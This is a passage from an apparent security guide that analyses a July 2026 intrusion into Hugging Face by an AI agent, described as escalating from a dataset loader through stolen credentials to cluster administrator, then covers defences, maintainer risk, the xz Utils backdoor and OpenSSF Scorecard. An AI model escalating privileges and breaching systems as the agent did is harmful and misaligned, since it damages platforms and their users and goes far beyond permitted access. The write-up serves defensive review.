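| One object gives up 136 keys | Which credentials can one account read, and when do they expire? | Revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began a wider replacement |
| A shared credential opens other clusters | Does any credential work in more than one place, and with what rights? | Replaced the credential; the 16 July list mentions no change to its rights |

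Hugging Face's fifth repair was to make sure that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes, on any day of the week. Its detection system had connected the signs of an attack but had not rated them serious enough to alert the staff on call. A design review of the dataset loader would probably not have found this problem.

It might not have found the connector either, since the connector was not part of the loader. A reviewer who draws only one component and its neighbours can miss a credential several steps away. But the reviewer only needed to notice that a program that opens strangers' files held a database password and could reach the metadata service. Delinea considers blocking the metadata service the most valuable single repair, because the intruder used the node's credentials in the steps that followed. That seems right, although the intruder already had some cloud keys from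 the worker and might have found another route.

These questions look more obvious in hindsight than they were. A review of a large platform produces dozens of possible problems, few of which ever lead to an attack. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face called the weaknesses familiar and wrote that a capable human could have exploited them. In Hugging Face's view, the difference was that the agent could try thousands of paths, most of which failed. If so, an organisation has less reason to leave a minor weakness unfixed just because an attacker would need to combine it with several others.

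The decisive mistakes in the intrusion were about permissions, and Hugging Face admitted that it "had wrongly provisioned" the connector. A shortage of people does not explain the intrusion very well. Hugging Face is a funded company with its own detection system, staff who responded around the clock, and the means to bring in outside forensic specialists. It had also tried to control what the dataset loader fetched. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that dataset pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as plumbing. He offered no measurements, but the loader and its permissions fit his description.

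### What each protection stops and costs

The intrusion also provides some evidence about the protections reviewers are likely to recommend. Five of these protections cover most of the gaps in a typical AI component.

An operator can put authentication in front of a component that lacks it, usually with a reverse proxy. This keeps strangers from reaching the component and any flaws its maintainers have not fixed. Leaving out authentication can also harm other organisations. Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) carries a Reuters report that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. The intruder used one of these sandboxes as its base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform and isolation had held.

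Authentication mostly adds administrative work. Each program that calls the component needs a credential, and someone has to store, replace and withdraw those credentials. Authentication does not stop a legitimate user from uploading a harmful file, or an attacker from using a stolen credential. Delinea describes the Hugging Face escalation as twelve steps, none of which defeated an authentication control. It calls ten of them "reads", which is too loose a term because one was the template injection. But trackr.live also concludes that, once inside, the intruder relied almost entirely on credentials and permissions that the cluster already accepted.

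Keeping a component off the public internet removes the most direct route to it. The operator gives it only a private address and lets the front end or a proxy handle outside requests. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* lists Hugging Face's main database among the systems where this worked. The database accepted connections only from approved places, and the intruder's two attempts timed out. With a private address, remote staff need a private network connection, and finding faults takes longer. A private address does not stop a harmful file that arrives through the front end, as the dataset did. It also helps much less once an attacker can join the private network, as the intruder did with a stolen key.

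A separate worker for untrusted files limits what a successful attack on the loader can reach. The operator has several ways to separate it:

- An ordinary process under its own user account is cheap, but it shares the machine with other programs and can read any file that the account can.
- A container gives the worker its own view of the file system. It still shares the core of the operating system, so a flaw there can let an attacker out.
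- A virtual machine has its own operating system. It is harder to escape from, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

Whichever the operator chooses, discarding the worker after each file is safest, because one user's file then cannot affect the next user's. This takes more computing time, and developers have to build a way to move files in and results out. It also won't help much if the worker still has access to everything else. Hugging Face already processed datasets in separate pods, but those pods held passwords and could reach the metadata service. The worker should have only the credentials it needs to collect a file and return the result.

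Restricting outbound traffic makes it harder for an attacker to download tools, send out stolen data or connect to other internal systems. The operator lists the addresses that a component needs, and the network blocks the rest. It matters that the network enforces the list, because a check inside a library covers only requests that go through the library. Hugging Face's dataset library had such a list and applied it correctly, as Elastic and Anzenna both report, but the list did not apply to local files, and code running in the worker could bypass it.

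The list also has to be short. According to noze, the intruder ran no server of its own and communicated through public services, such as text- and file-sharing sites, and through datasets on Hugging Face's platform. A rule that blocks only addresses with a bad reputation would have missed this traffic. Even a strict list leaves a way out if it includes a service where the attacker can store data, and a worker that writes its results to a public platform needs access to one.

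Strict rules can also break components that nobody realised depended on open access. KubeFM's *We Broke Our EKS Cluster Autoscaler with the AL2023 Migration* (2026) describes how the engineer Dilshan Wijesooriya moved a cluster to a newer version of Amazon's operating system, which blocks pods from reaching the metadata service by default. The autoscaler, which adds and removes machines as demand changes, had been using the node's credentials, and it lost its permissions without any obvious error. Wijesooriya recommends giving such programs their own credentials and testing this outside production before changing the operating system.

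An attacker gains less from stealing a credential that has few rights and expires soon. Each component gets its own credential, which covers only that component's tasks and expires after minutes or hours. *Joining Services via Kubernetes ServiceAccount Token*, from the documentation for the access-control product Teleport, advises against a single token that lets every kind of service join a cluster, and tells operators to restrict each token to the roles that the service needs. Hugging Face's shared connector is an example of what can happen without these limits.

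Narrow permissions did limit the intruder elsewhere in the same attack. Anzenna reports that Amazon's cloud refused every call made with the node's credentials that would have changed something, so the intruder could look around but not take control. Delinea adds that the intruder sent its destructive calls only as dry runs, which test a permission without making the change, but the refusals still show that the permissions were missing. A check on which build scripts could run also blocked the intruder when it tried to use its write access to some of the company's internal code.

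A program has to renew short-lived credentials, and a failed renewal can stop the service. Working out the smallest set of rights a component needs is slow, because it may need some of them only occasionally. Granting too few causes failures, which is probably why many operators grant too many.

Token expiry alone would not have done much to stop the intruder at Hugging Face. By Delinea's timeline, the intruder read the worker's cluster token at 10:10 on 11 July and became administrator of the two clusters at 22:43 the same day. The storage driver's tokens were valid for 24 hours, longer than the escalation took. A one-hour limit would have forced the intruder to request new tokens, but it could have done that through the same official interface as before, so removing the right to request them would have been more effective.

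Expiry gives even less protection when an attacker steals a signing key, the secret a service uses to mark its tokens as genuine. The intruder found one among the cluster's secrets and used it to issue tokens. Encrypting the stored key would not have prevented this, as trackr.live explains, because the cluster decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it. An operator can keep the key in a separate service that signs tokens but never releases the key. An attacker who takes over a program with unlimited access to that service can still make it sign anything, so trackr.live recommends also checking who each token is for and how long it lasts. If the signing service fails, nobody can sign in, because every new token depends on it.

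## Judging whether a project has enough maintainers

Limiting what a component can reach reduces the damage from a bad release or an unfixed flaw, but the operator still depends on the component's maintainers to fix vulnerabilities and keep harmful code out of releases. Many projects have only one maintainer. Open Source Security (2025) counted about 7 million such projects among the 11.8 million that the database ecosyste.ms tracks. The database has no maintainer count for another 4 million, so about nine in ten projects with a known count have one maintainer. Most of these are probably small and little used. But BMann Consulting's *Open Source is one person* repeats the same source's finding that about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages also have only one maintainer.

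### People who know, review and publish the code

A "maintainer count" can mean any of three numbers, which often differ within one project.

- The bus factor, or truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave the project in serious trouble. It measures how many people know the code.
- The number of reviewers is the number of people who read others' changes before the project accepts them.
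- The number of publishers is the number of people who can upload a release to the registry.

Suppose three people write a document loader. Two of them review each other's changes, and only one of the three holds the registry account. The project might have a bus factor of two, but if the account holder disappears, the others can still write a fix but may be unable to release it under the package's name.

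*A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (Théo Zimmermann, 2020) treats losing a project's only maintainer and losing the only person who understands part of its code as separate risks. A popular package with many contributors can still depend on one maintainer, and having several maintainers doesn't guarantee that more than one of them understands each part of the code.

Zimmermann examined 50,000 packages that at least two active projects with different owners relied on. Of these, 18% had a single contributor. About a third of the packages belonged to an organisation with at least two public members, and only a third of the rest had two or more people with access, which leaves roughly 45% of the packages with one person who could apparently accept changes. GitHub does not publish who has write access, so he counted the people a project can assign tasks to, a method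 he thinks overstates the number of maintainers.

### Calculating a bus factor

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, published a method that needs only a project's source code and its change history. Their program first removes documentation, examples and third-party code, and merges the different names and e-mail addresses that one developer has used. It then gives each developer a score for each file, the degree of authorship (DOA):

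DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Creating a file raises the score by nearly as much as seven later changes by the same developer. Other people's changes lower the score, but slowly, because of the logarithm. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

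Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it 10 times, Ben has changed it 20 times, and Chloe has changed it twice.

| Developer | Calculation | Score | Share of highest score | Author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 10 − 0.321 × ln 23 | 5.02 | 87% | Yes |
| Ben | 3.293 + 0.164 × 20 − 0.321 × ln 13 | 5.75 | 100% | Yes |
| Chloe | 3.293 + 0.164 × 2 − 0.321 × ln 31 | 2.52 | 44% | No |

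Now suppose this is file 5 in a project of ten files, and the same calculation gives these authors for the whole project:

| Files | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Ana |
| 5 and 6 | Ana and Ben |
| 7 and 8 | Ben |
| 9 and 10 | Chloe |

The program repeatedly removes the author with the most files, and it stops when fewer than half of the files have an author left. Ana has six files, so the program removes her first. Files 1 to 4 now have no author, but the other six do, so the program continues. It removes Ben next because he has four files, the most of any remaining author. Only files 9 and 10 still have an author, so the program stops. The truck factor is the number of people removed, which is two.

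The truck factor can depend on the authorship of a few files. If Ben were not an author of files 5 and 6, removing Ana would leave only four files with an author, and the truck factor would be one.

Avelino and colleagues ran the program on 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was one in 45 of them (34%) and two in another 42 (31%). The highest was 57, for the Linux kernel without its drivers.

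The researchers also asked the projects' developers whether the results were right, and got usable replies from 62 projects. In 84% of the clear answers, developers agreed at least partly that the program had found the main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble, and most of those who disagreed expected somebody else to take over. So the method seems better at identifying who knows the code than at predicting what happens when they leave.

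Several things can distort the number:

- **Peripheral files.** Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included the thousands of short installation recipes that users contribute. Without the recipes it was two.
- **Former developers.** The formula is slow to transfer authorship, so someone who left years ago can still count. Developers of six projects rejected the program's list because other people now ran the project.
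- **Duplicate identities.** *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) uses a simpler definition, the fewest developers who made half of a project's commits (recorded changes). Across 189.9 million projects, the share with a bus factor of one rose from 90.15% to 96.48% once the researchers had merged identities that belonged to the same person.
- **AI-written code.** The history credits whoever commits the code, even if an AI tool wrote it and the developer barely read it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how this affects the truck factor.

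Because the definitions differ, it makes little sense to compare bus factors from different tools.

### Unread changes and stolen accounts

In a one-person project, the maintainer's changes can reach users without independent review. The package registry does not reliably review them either. *Small World with High Risks* (Markus Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found no systematic vetting of code published on npm. A second maintainer helps only if each needs the other's approval to make changes, which many projects do not require.

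An attacker who steals a publisher's account can also release a harmful version without changing anything on GitHub, since npm did not require a package to have a public repository. In July 2018 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of eslint-scope, a popular npm package, and released a version that tried to send users' files to a remote server.

*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) found that phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up their login, was the most common confirmed starting point, with five cases. Phishing also defeats one-time codes from an authenticator app. The survey recommends passkeys or similar phishing-resistant methods for the developer's e-mail, password manager and registry accounts. A lone maintainer can adopt these in an afternoon, so this is one of the easier weaknesses for a small project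 to fix.

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far a stolen npm account could spread harmful code. They defined a package's reach as all the packages that depend on it, either directly or through other packages. A maintainer's reach combines the reach of every package they can publish.

"Small World with High Risks" studied 676,539 npm packages and 199,327 maintainers, using data up to April 2018. Someone who installed an average package was also trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers. In total, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. The researchers started with the maintainer who had the largest reach, then repeatedly added the one who extended the group's reach most. Twenty maintainers were enough to reach more than half of npm.

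This is a worst case. Reach counts packages rather than installations and does not account for the protection that pinning gives. One of the largest accounts most likely belonged to several developers at Microsoft. The data are also more than eight years old and cover only npm, so the figure of 20 may not hold today or for PyPI.

The basic point carries over to an AI platform, whose operator also trusts every publisher in the dependency tree. Concentration also means that protecting a few accounts can greatly reduce the risk. The researchers calculated that a vetting process that made about 140 maintainers trustworthy would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

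### Pressure on a tired maintainer

An attacker can gain access to a package without stealing an account, by asking the maintainer for it. Dominic Tarr, who wrote the npm package event-stream, gave commit access to a stranger who asked, according to Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* (2019). The stranger added code to steal users' bitcoin wallets. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the attacker also obtained publishing rights and then removed Tarr as a maintainer. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) describes the package as inactive and no longer of use to Tarr, which makes his decision easier to understand.

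The attack on xz Utils took far longer. Many Linux systems use its compression library, and Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". On Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, the program that accepts remote logins loaded this library. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events from public e-mails and code changes.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, and more useful patches followed. From April 2022, someone calling himself Jigar Kumar complained repeatedly that Collin was too slow to accept patches. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether Collin still maintained the Java version, and later urged him to pass on part of the project. Collin explained in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, but the two correspondents kept pressing him. By the end of the month Collin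 called Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that many people believe the accounts that bullied Collin were sock puppets, fake identities created for that purpose. The timeline presents the same view, partly because many of their addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. Nobody has proved who controlled the accounts.

Tan was adding changes directly to the project by December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) reports that co-maintainers did not need anyone to approve their code. In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in binary files that looked like test data, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. The downloadable package contained an altered build script, not present in the source repository, that inserted the backdoor during the build. The backdoor let the attacker run commands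 on affected machines without logging in.

In early March, automated checks on Red Hat's systems reported errors in the library. Tan published a supposed fix, which misled people about the cause, and then a new version of the backdoor. Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, found the backdoor and warned the public on 29 March. By then it had reached development and test versions of Debian and Fedora.

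The project became more dangerous when Tan joined, even though a simple count of maintainers would have shown an improvement, from one to two. The pressure on Collin probably contributed to Tan's bigger role, but it doesn't fully explain it. Collin suggested the role on 19 May, before most of the hostile e-mails arrived and after Tan had done months of useful work. From Collin's position, a capable volunteer was offering the help he needed.

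An approval rule might have stopped Tan, but Collin himself merged the 2023 patches that prepared the code for the backdoor, and few reviewers would have studied binary test files. A reviewer who read only the repository could not have seen the altered build script.

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), told Techzine that his team had since seen similar pressure on other projects, with attackers submitting bad patches while fake accounts endorsed them in the comments. Language models make convincing fake contributors easier to create, but a maintainer still has to check each one by hand.

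### When the main developers leave

A project can stop producing fixes without being attacked. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2016 algorithm to each year in the history of 1,932 popular GitHub projects to find moments when all the developers in the truck factor had left.

This had happened in 315 projects (16%). Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning at least one new main developer took over. One person was enough in 86% of the survivors, and in 64% the new developer arrived within a year. That is encouraging for the project, but a year is a long time for an operator to wait for a security fix.

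In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, with much bleaker results. They found that 89% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered. The title calls it a myth that such a loss is critical, but the results show only that it is common, and most of the affected projects never found a replacement.

The two studies disagree so much partly because they looked at different projects. Avelino and colleagues chose the most popular repositories in six programming languages, whereas Nourry and colleagues accepted any project with at least 20 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 10 contributors and two years of history. The studies also defined leaving differently. In the 2019 study, a developer had left if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. The study therefore did not count a project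 as a loss if everyone stopped at once, which probably makes the 16% too low and the 41% too high.

Nourry and colleagues seem to have assumed that any developer with no commits for a year had left. Some of those developers may have been on a break, and some of the projects may have been finished. An AI gateway or inference server that has to keep up with new models is unlikely to be finished, so a year without commits would be more worrying there than in a small library.

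Neither study offers a reliable way to predict which projects will recover after losing their main developers. In the 2019 study, the surviving projects were younger and had slightly fewer developers than the others, while in the 2024 study they were older and had more contributors.

The 2019 study also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over a project. Just over half of those who explained their motives had been using the software, so a component with many professional users has a better chance of finding a successor. The barriers they mentioned most were lack of time (seven people) and lack of access to the main repository (five). A project can remove the second barrier by giving a trusted person access before anyone needs it.

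One departure can affect several components at once. Schueller and Wachs (2022), in *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, found that only 59 people were the most active developers of the 100 most downloaded Rust libraries, so some people filled that role for more than one library. An operator who counts maintainers separately for each component would miss this overlap.

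Company backing reduces the risk that a volunteer burns out, and some developers in both studies by Avelino and colleagues thought that the truck factor hardly mattered in a sponsored project. But sponsors can also leave. GitHub stopped maintaining its Android app, PocketHub, in which one employee was the author of 78% of the source files, and community developers then continued the work slowly.

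### Missing security knowledge

Even a committed maintainer may not know enough about security. Someone who is good at scheduling work on graphics processors won't necessarily recognise an unsafe way to load a file, and in a small team there may be nobody else to ask. Robinson describes volunteers who have no security budget and a stream of AI-generated reports to answer. Sorting such reports takes experience. In one case from the Techzine article, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman found that only four of the 30 vulnerabilities a leading AI model flagged were real.

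The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the others. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues say that OpenSSL, an encryption library, had a single developer until the discovery of the serious Heartbleed flaw in 2014. But one case cannot show that a second developer would have found the flaw. The pickle flaw in large companies' inference servers also suggests that having security specialists helps only if one of them looks at the relevant code.

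### What is known about AI packages

There seems to be no good published count of the maintainers behind widely used AI packages in 2025 or 2026. Contributor totals, like the one for LibreChat, don't show how many maintainers a project has.

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which covers 14 open language-model projects, offers indirect evidence. It found that the expertise and effort needed to maintain training software limited outside contributions, so most development stayed within core teams. The same may be true of inference servers, which are also hard to work on. It may be less true of agent frameworks and data loaders, where a newcomer can add a small connector. Projects of either kind can be well known and still depend on a few specialists.

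*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), which studies Python libraries without third-party dependencies, describes how an operator can count the publishers for a specific component. The operator installs the package in an empty environment, lists every package this installs, and collects the distinct PyPI maintainer accounts for all of them. The count is inexact because people may share an account or have more than one. If a build pipeline publishes the releases, the count may also miss people who can publish by changing the pipeline. It is still a better guide to how many people could insert harmful code than the number of contributors.

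### Larger teams and more accounts

A project can also have too many people with access. reviewdog publishes ready-made steps that other projects use in their build pipelines. On 11 March 2025 an attacker replaced one of these steps with a malicious version for just under two hours. StepSecurity reports that reviewdog automatically invited contributors to a team with write access, which had 118 members.

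Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) reports that the attacker compromised an existing reviewdog member's account, correcting the maintainers' initial suspicion that the attacker had used the automatic invitations. Unit 42 (2025) traced the attack back to November 2024 and to another project, SpotBugs, from which the attackers reached reviewdog. The security of a project that gives many people access therefore also depends on how well those people protect themselves elsewhere.

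The rules for access matter as much as the number of maintainers. Assume, purely for illustration, that each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and that thefts are independent. If any single account can publish a release, the chance that an attacker gains that power is 1% with one maintainer, 4.9% with five and about 69% with 118. If every release needs two accounts, the chance for the team of five falls to about 0.1%. The true figures are unknown, and thefts may not be independent, since one phishing campaign can catch several people at once. Even so, a team of five is safer than one person only if its members check each other. Without those checks, the larger team has more people to write fixes but also more accounts that can be stolen.

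Yehudi, Goble and Jay (2023), in *Individual context-free online community health indicators*, followed 38 open-source projects for about a year. They concluded that individual health indicators, taken without context, did not identify which projects would last. The test was weak because no project was abandoned and only one closed, as planned, so there was almost no failure to predict. Their more useful finding is that similar numbers meant very different things in different projects. They therefore recommend assessing one project at a time and combining its numbers with knowledge of its circumstances.

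### Questions to answer in an hour

An adopter can answer most of the following questions from the registry page, the repository and the release history. A poor answer matters more for a gateway that holds every provider key than for a small library with little access, so the design review should come first.

1. **Who can publish, and who published the last five releases?** If the same person published them all, ask whether anyone else has the access and has tried using it.
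2. **Who approved the main author's last 20 changes?** If nobody did, assume that the project has no second reader. Automated review scores can help here, but they need checking too.
3. **Who else has changed the part of the code that the platform uses?** Look at the past year only, and ignore documentation and spelling fixes. This is a rough bus factor for the code that matters.
4. **What happened the last time the main author was away?** Find a month in which they made no commits and see whether others answered reports and released fixes.
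5. **Has anyone gained merge or publishing rights in the past year?** Look for a public explanation and for other work under the same name. If new accounts had been demanding the change, ask the maintainers about it. A clean record is no guarantee, since Jia Tan had one too.
6. **Who pays the main developers?** If one company employs them all, it could end the project with one decision. If nobody pays them, ask what would happen if they ran out of time.
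7. **Do the same people maintain other components in the platform?** If they do, plan for losing those components together.
8. **What would the organisation do if releases stopped tomorrow?** It could switch to another component, copy the code into its own and patch it there, or start a fork, an independently maintained version. Each option needs someone with the time and skill to do it, so write down that person's name before adopting the component.

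## Checking how a project reviews its code

A project's history can show that somebody approved every change, but not how carefully they read it. On GitHub, a developer normally proposes a change as a pull request, a page that displays the lines the change would add and remove. Another developer reads and approves it, and someone then merges it into the official code. Most reviewers want to know whether the change works and whether others can maintain it. A reviewer thinking about security also asks what an attacker could do with it.

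### What a security-minded reviewer looks for

Suppose a contributor wants to speed up the document loader in the university's chat assistant. The change saves the text of each converted document in a folder and reuses it when the same file arrives again. The change works and passes the automated tests.

The reviewer follows the outsider's data through the new code. If the loader saves the text as a pickle file, anyone who can write to the folder can run code in the loader, so a plain text file would be safer. If the saved file takes its name from the upload, a crafted name might point outside the folder. Two employees who upload different files called "contract.pdf" might also get each other's text. If nothing ever deletes the saved files, an outsider can fill the disk. Tests usually use ordinary files, so they would probably miss these problems.

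The reviewer also looks at the parts of the change that are not program code. A new dependency adds publishers whom every user has to trust. A change to the build pipeline can let a stranger's pull request run with access to the project's credentials. It is hard to tell whether compiled programs match the source code, as OpenSSF explains in its guide to checking projects, so the reviewer can ask the contributor to remove them and build from source. If a change described as a speed improvement also touches the login code, the reviewer should ask why.

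### Requiring a second approver

A project keeps its official code on a main branch. GitHub's branch protection settings block changes to that branch unless they follow rules the project has set. Without these settings, anyone with write access can usually change the official code directly, even if the project has a written guideline that changes should be reviewed.

OpenSSF sorts the settings into five levels. A project has to complete one level before it gets credit for the next.

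| Level | Main settings | What they prevent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can overwrite the branch's history or delete the branch | Someone hiding an earlier change | 3 |
| 2 | At least one reviewer approves each change, including its latest version | One ordinary account merging code alone | 6 |
| 3 | At least one automated check passes | Merging code that fails the project's tests | 8 |
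| 4 | Two reviewers approve, and so does whoever is responsible for that part of the code | One stolen account approving another's harmful change | 9 |
| 5 | New edits cancel earlier approvals, and administrators follow the same rules | Adding harmful code after approval, or bypassing the rules | 10 |

The rule about administrators matters most in a small project, where the main author is usually an administrator. Until the project reaches level 5, its rules may not apply to that author, whose account an attacker would most like to steal. Outsiders often cannot see this setting. OpenSSF's scoring tool treats settings it has no permission to read as if they were in place, so an outsider's result can be too high. An adopter can ask the maintainers about the setting, or check whether the main author's recent changes went in without approval.

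GitHub can require a second account to approve a change, but it cannot ensure that anyone reads the code. A reviewer may approve a change because they trust its author, as probably happened with some of the preparatory patches in xz Utils, or the second account may belong to the same person. If a project has only two maintainers and one is on holiday, an urgent security fix has to wait unless somebody suspends the rule.

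### What a one-person project can do

Requiring a second person to approve changes would stop work on a project with one maintainer. OpenSSF advises such projects to recruit reviewers, ideally from other organisations, and notes that small teams sometimes aim to review only some of their changes, such as half.

Automated analysis is the easiest to start with. A static analysis tool reads the code without running it and reports suspicious patterns, such as a user's text ending up in a command. It can examine every change, but it is poor at noticing omissions, such as a missing login. Someone also has to sort through the results. Coverity Scan's *transformers* (2026) lists 506 possible defects in the 1.2 million lines of Hugging Face's Transformers library, 275 of them still outstanding in March 2026. Many may have nothing to do with security.

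Language models can also review code. Aniszczyk and colleagues think they can supply security knowledge that a team lacks, but warn that people who don't understand the problem get worse results and that it is easy to spend a whole budget on one task. A model might catch a flaw, but its review does not improve the bus factor, because it leaves no second person who understands the change and could take over. For this reason, OpenSSF does not count a model's review as code review.

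Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of unexpected or random data to see what breaks. It suits a document loader because the loader is built to read files from strangers. The maintainer writes a short program that passes the data to the loader, and the fuzzer looks for inputs that make the loader crash or hang. Attackers can also fuzz published code, so it helps if the maintainer does it first. Fuzzing would not normally reveal that the loader shows one employee another employee's document, because that flaw doesn't cause a crash.

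In an outside audit, specialists read the code for a fixed period and report what they find. An audit brings in human judgement, but volunteer maintainers can rarely afford one, and the report covers only one version of the code. An adopter should check which version and which parts the auditors read, and whether the maintainer fixed the problems they found.

Delayed merging takes almost no extra work. The maintainer opens a pull request for each change, waits a few days, and rereads it before merging it. The wait gives users a chance to object and makes it easier for the maintainer to notice problems. Delayed merging works best against honest mistakes, and urgent fixes have to skip the wait.

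None of these options reliably stops someone who has stolen the maintainer's account, because they can switch off the analysis and ignore the delay. A passkey protects against account theft better than any of these options.

### How OpenSSF Scorecard works

OpenSSF's free tool Scorecard measures some of this automatically. It examines a repository on GitHub or GitLab for signs of 18 practices and scores each from 0 to 10. OpenSSF weights each check by how serious it considers the risk.

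| Check | Weight | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | No build steps that let outsiders run code with the project's access |
| Binary-Artifacts | 7.5 | No compiled programs among the source files |
| Branch-Protection | 7.5 | The settings in the five levels above |
| Code-Review | 7.5 | Approval of recent changes by a second person |
| Dependency-Update-Tool | 7.5 | A tool that proposes dependency updates |
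| Maintained | 7.5 | Activity in the past 90 days |
| Signed-Releases | 7.5 | Cryptographic signatures on releases |
| Token-Permissions | 7.5 | Build steps with read-only access by default |
| Vulnerabilities | 7.5 | No known unfixed vulnerabilities |
| Fuzzing | 5 | Use of a recognised fuzzing tool |
| Packaging | 5 | A pipeline that publishes the package |
| Pinned-Dependencies | 5 | Dependencies fixed to exact versions |
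| SAST | 5 | Static analysis |
| Security-Policy | 5 | A published security policy |
| CI-Tests | 2.5 | Automated tests before merging |
| CII-Best-Practices | 2.5 | A badge from a separate OpenSSF programme |
| Contributors | 2.5 | Recent contributors from several organisations |
| License | 2.5 | A published licence |

Scorecard's total is a weighted average of the check scores. If only three checks gave a result, with 10 for Dangerous-Workflow (weight 10), 0 for Code-Review (weight 7.5) and 10 for License (weight 2.5), the total would be (10 × 10 + 7.5 × 0 + 2.5 × 10) ÷ 20, or about 6.3. Scorecard leaves out any check it cannot decide, so two projects' totals may cover different practices.

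Averaging can hide a serious gap. By the same formula, a project with zero for both Code-Review and Branch-Protection and ten for everything else would score 8.6. OpenSSF warns that projects can reach the same total in different ways and that the total does not show what a given project does.

Even the individual Scorecard checks measure only part of the practices they are named after. Code-Review looks at roughly the last 30 changes and counts a change as reviewed if it has a formal approval or if someone other than its author merged it, even if that person didn't read it. Contributors relies on the employers people list on their GitHub profiles. Maintained gives no credit to projects less than 90 days old, which penalises new AI tools however active their developers are. Scorecard can't check whether maintainers protect their accounts with a second login step, because GitHub keeps that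 private. It also examines the repository even when the user enters a package name, so it would miss harmful code that exists only in the published version.

In *OpenSSF Scorecard*, Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022) compared the results of an earlier version of Scorecard with their own manual findings. For each of 15 checks, they examined 50 repositories behind widely used npm and PyPI packages. The tool missed 12 licences because they were in files it did not search. It also gave full marks for safe build steps to repositories that had no build steps, and full marks on four checks to empty repositories. But when the researchers built a test repository with a dangerous build step, the tool identified the exact line.

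Some of these errors no longer occur. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) looked at 50 repositories for each of three affected checks and found that the tool now reports no result when there is nothing to examine.

### Reading one AI project's score

Ecosyste.ms lists a Scorecard result of 4.4 out of 10 for Hugging Face's Transformers library, dated 11 August 2025. That is higher than about 90% of the npm repositories that Zahan and Williams studied, which scored 3.6 or less.

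The Code-Review score is 9, because 27 of the last 30 changes had an approval. This is much better than the total suggests. An adopter should check who made the three unapproved changes and whether they touched code that loads files or publishes releases. An adopter can also open a few of the approved changes to see how carefully they were reviewed. Reviewers probably read the code if they asked questions and the author changed something in response, but probably didn't if they approved a thousand lines within two minutes. The Branch-Protection result helps show whether GitHub requires these approvals or the team just has good habits.

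The next step is to find the low scores that pulled the total down and decide which matter. A zero for Signed-Releases means little to someone who installs the library from PyPI, since the check looks for signatures on GitHub. It is far more worrying if Dangerous-Workflow scores zero, because an outsider might be able to take over the pipeline. The result is also more than a year old, so the adopter should run the tool again. The new run will include three checks that OpenSSF leaves out of its weekly scan to save computing costs (CI-Tests, Contributors and Dependency-Update-Tool), so the total may change even if the project has not.

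Comparing totals between projects is much less useful. The table adds two smaller Hugging Face libraries and Ollama TUI, an individual developer's client for running local models. OpenSSF (2026) scored Ollama TUI in May 2026.

| Project | Total | Code-Review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama TUI | 6.8 | 0 (none of 19 changes approved) | OpenSSF |
| huggingface_hub | 6.2 | 9 | Ecosyste.ms |
| Evaluate | 4.8 | 6 (19 of 30 approved) | Ecosyste.ms |
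| Transformers | 4.4 | 9 (27 of 30 approved) | Ecosyste.ms |

Of these four projects, the one with no approved changes has the highest total Scorecard score, so choosing by the total would select the worst-reviewed code. A small repository probably has fewer build steps and stray files that can lower its score, and several checks give points when a problem is absent.

### Do projects with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities?

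Zahan and Williams carried out the largest study of this question. They started with 2.1 million npm packages and kept those with a GitHub repository, at least one dependency and at least one other package that relied on them. They dropped repositories that held several packages, because packages in the same repository share one score. That left 172,999 repositories, and they obtained scores for 146,951.

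Few of these projects reviewed their code. 74.6% scored zero on Code-Review, and 85.9% scored zero on Branch-Protection. Many presumably have a single maintainer, so a zero does not always mean that the project neglected a safeguard it could have used.

The study measured three outcomes:

- **Open vulnerabilities** are known, unfixed vulnerabilities in the project and its dependencies. The median was 1, but the mean was 16.4.
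- **Update time** is how long, on average over its lifetime, a package kept using an outdated direct dependency after a newer version came out. The mean was 634 days.
- **Repair time** is the same measure for dependencies with a known vulnerability and an available fix. The mean was 1,085 days. Only about 22,000 packages had the necessary data.

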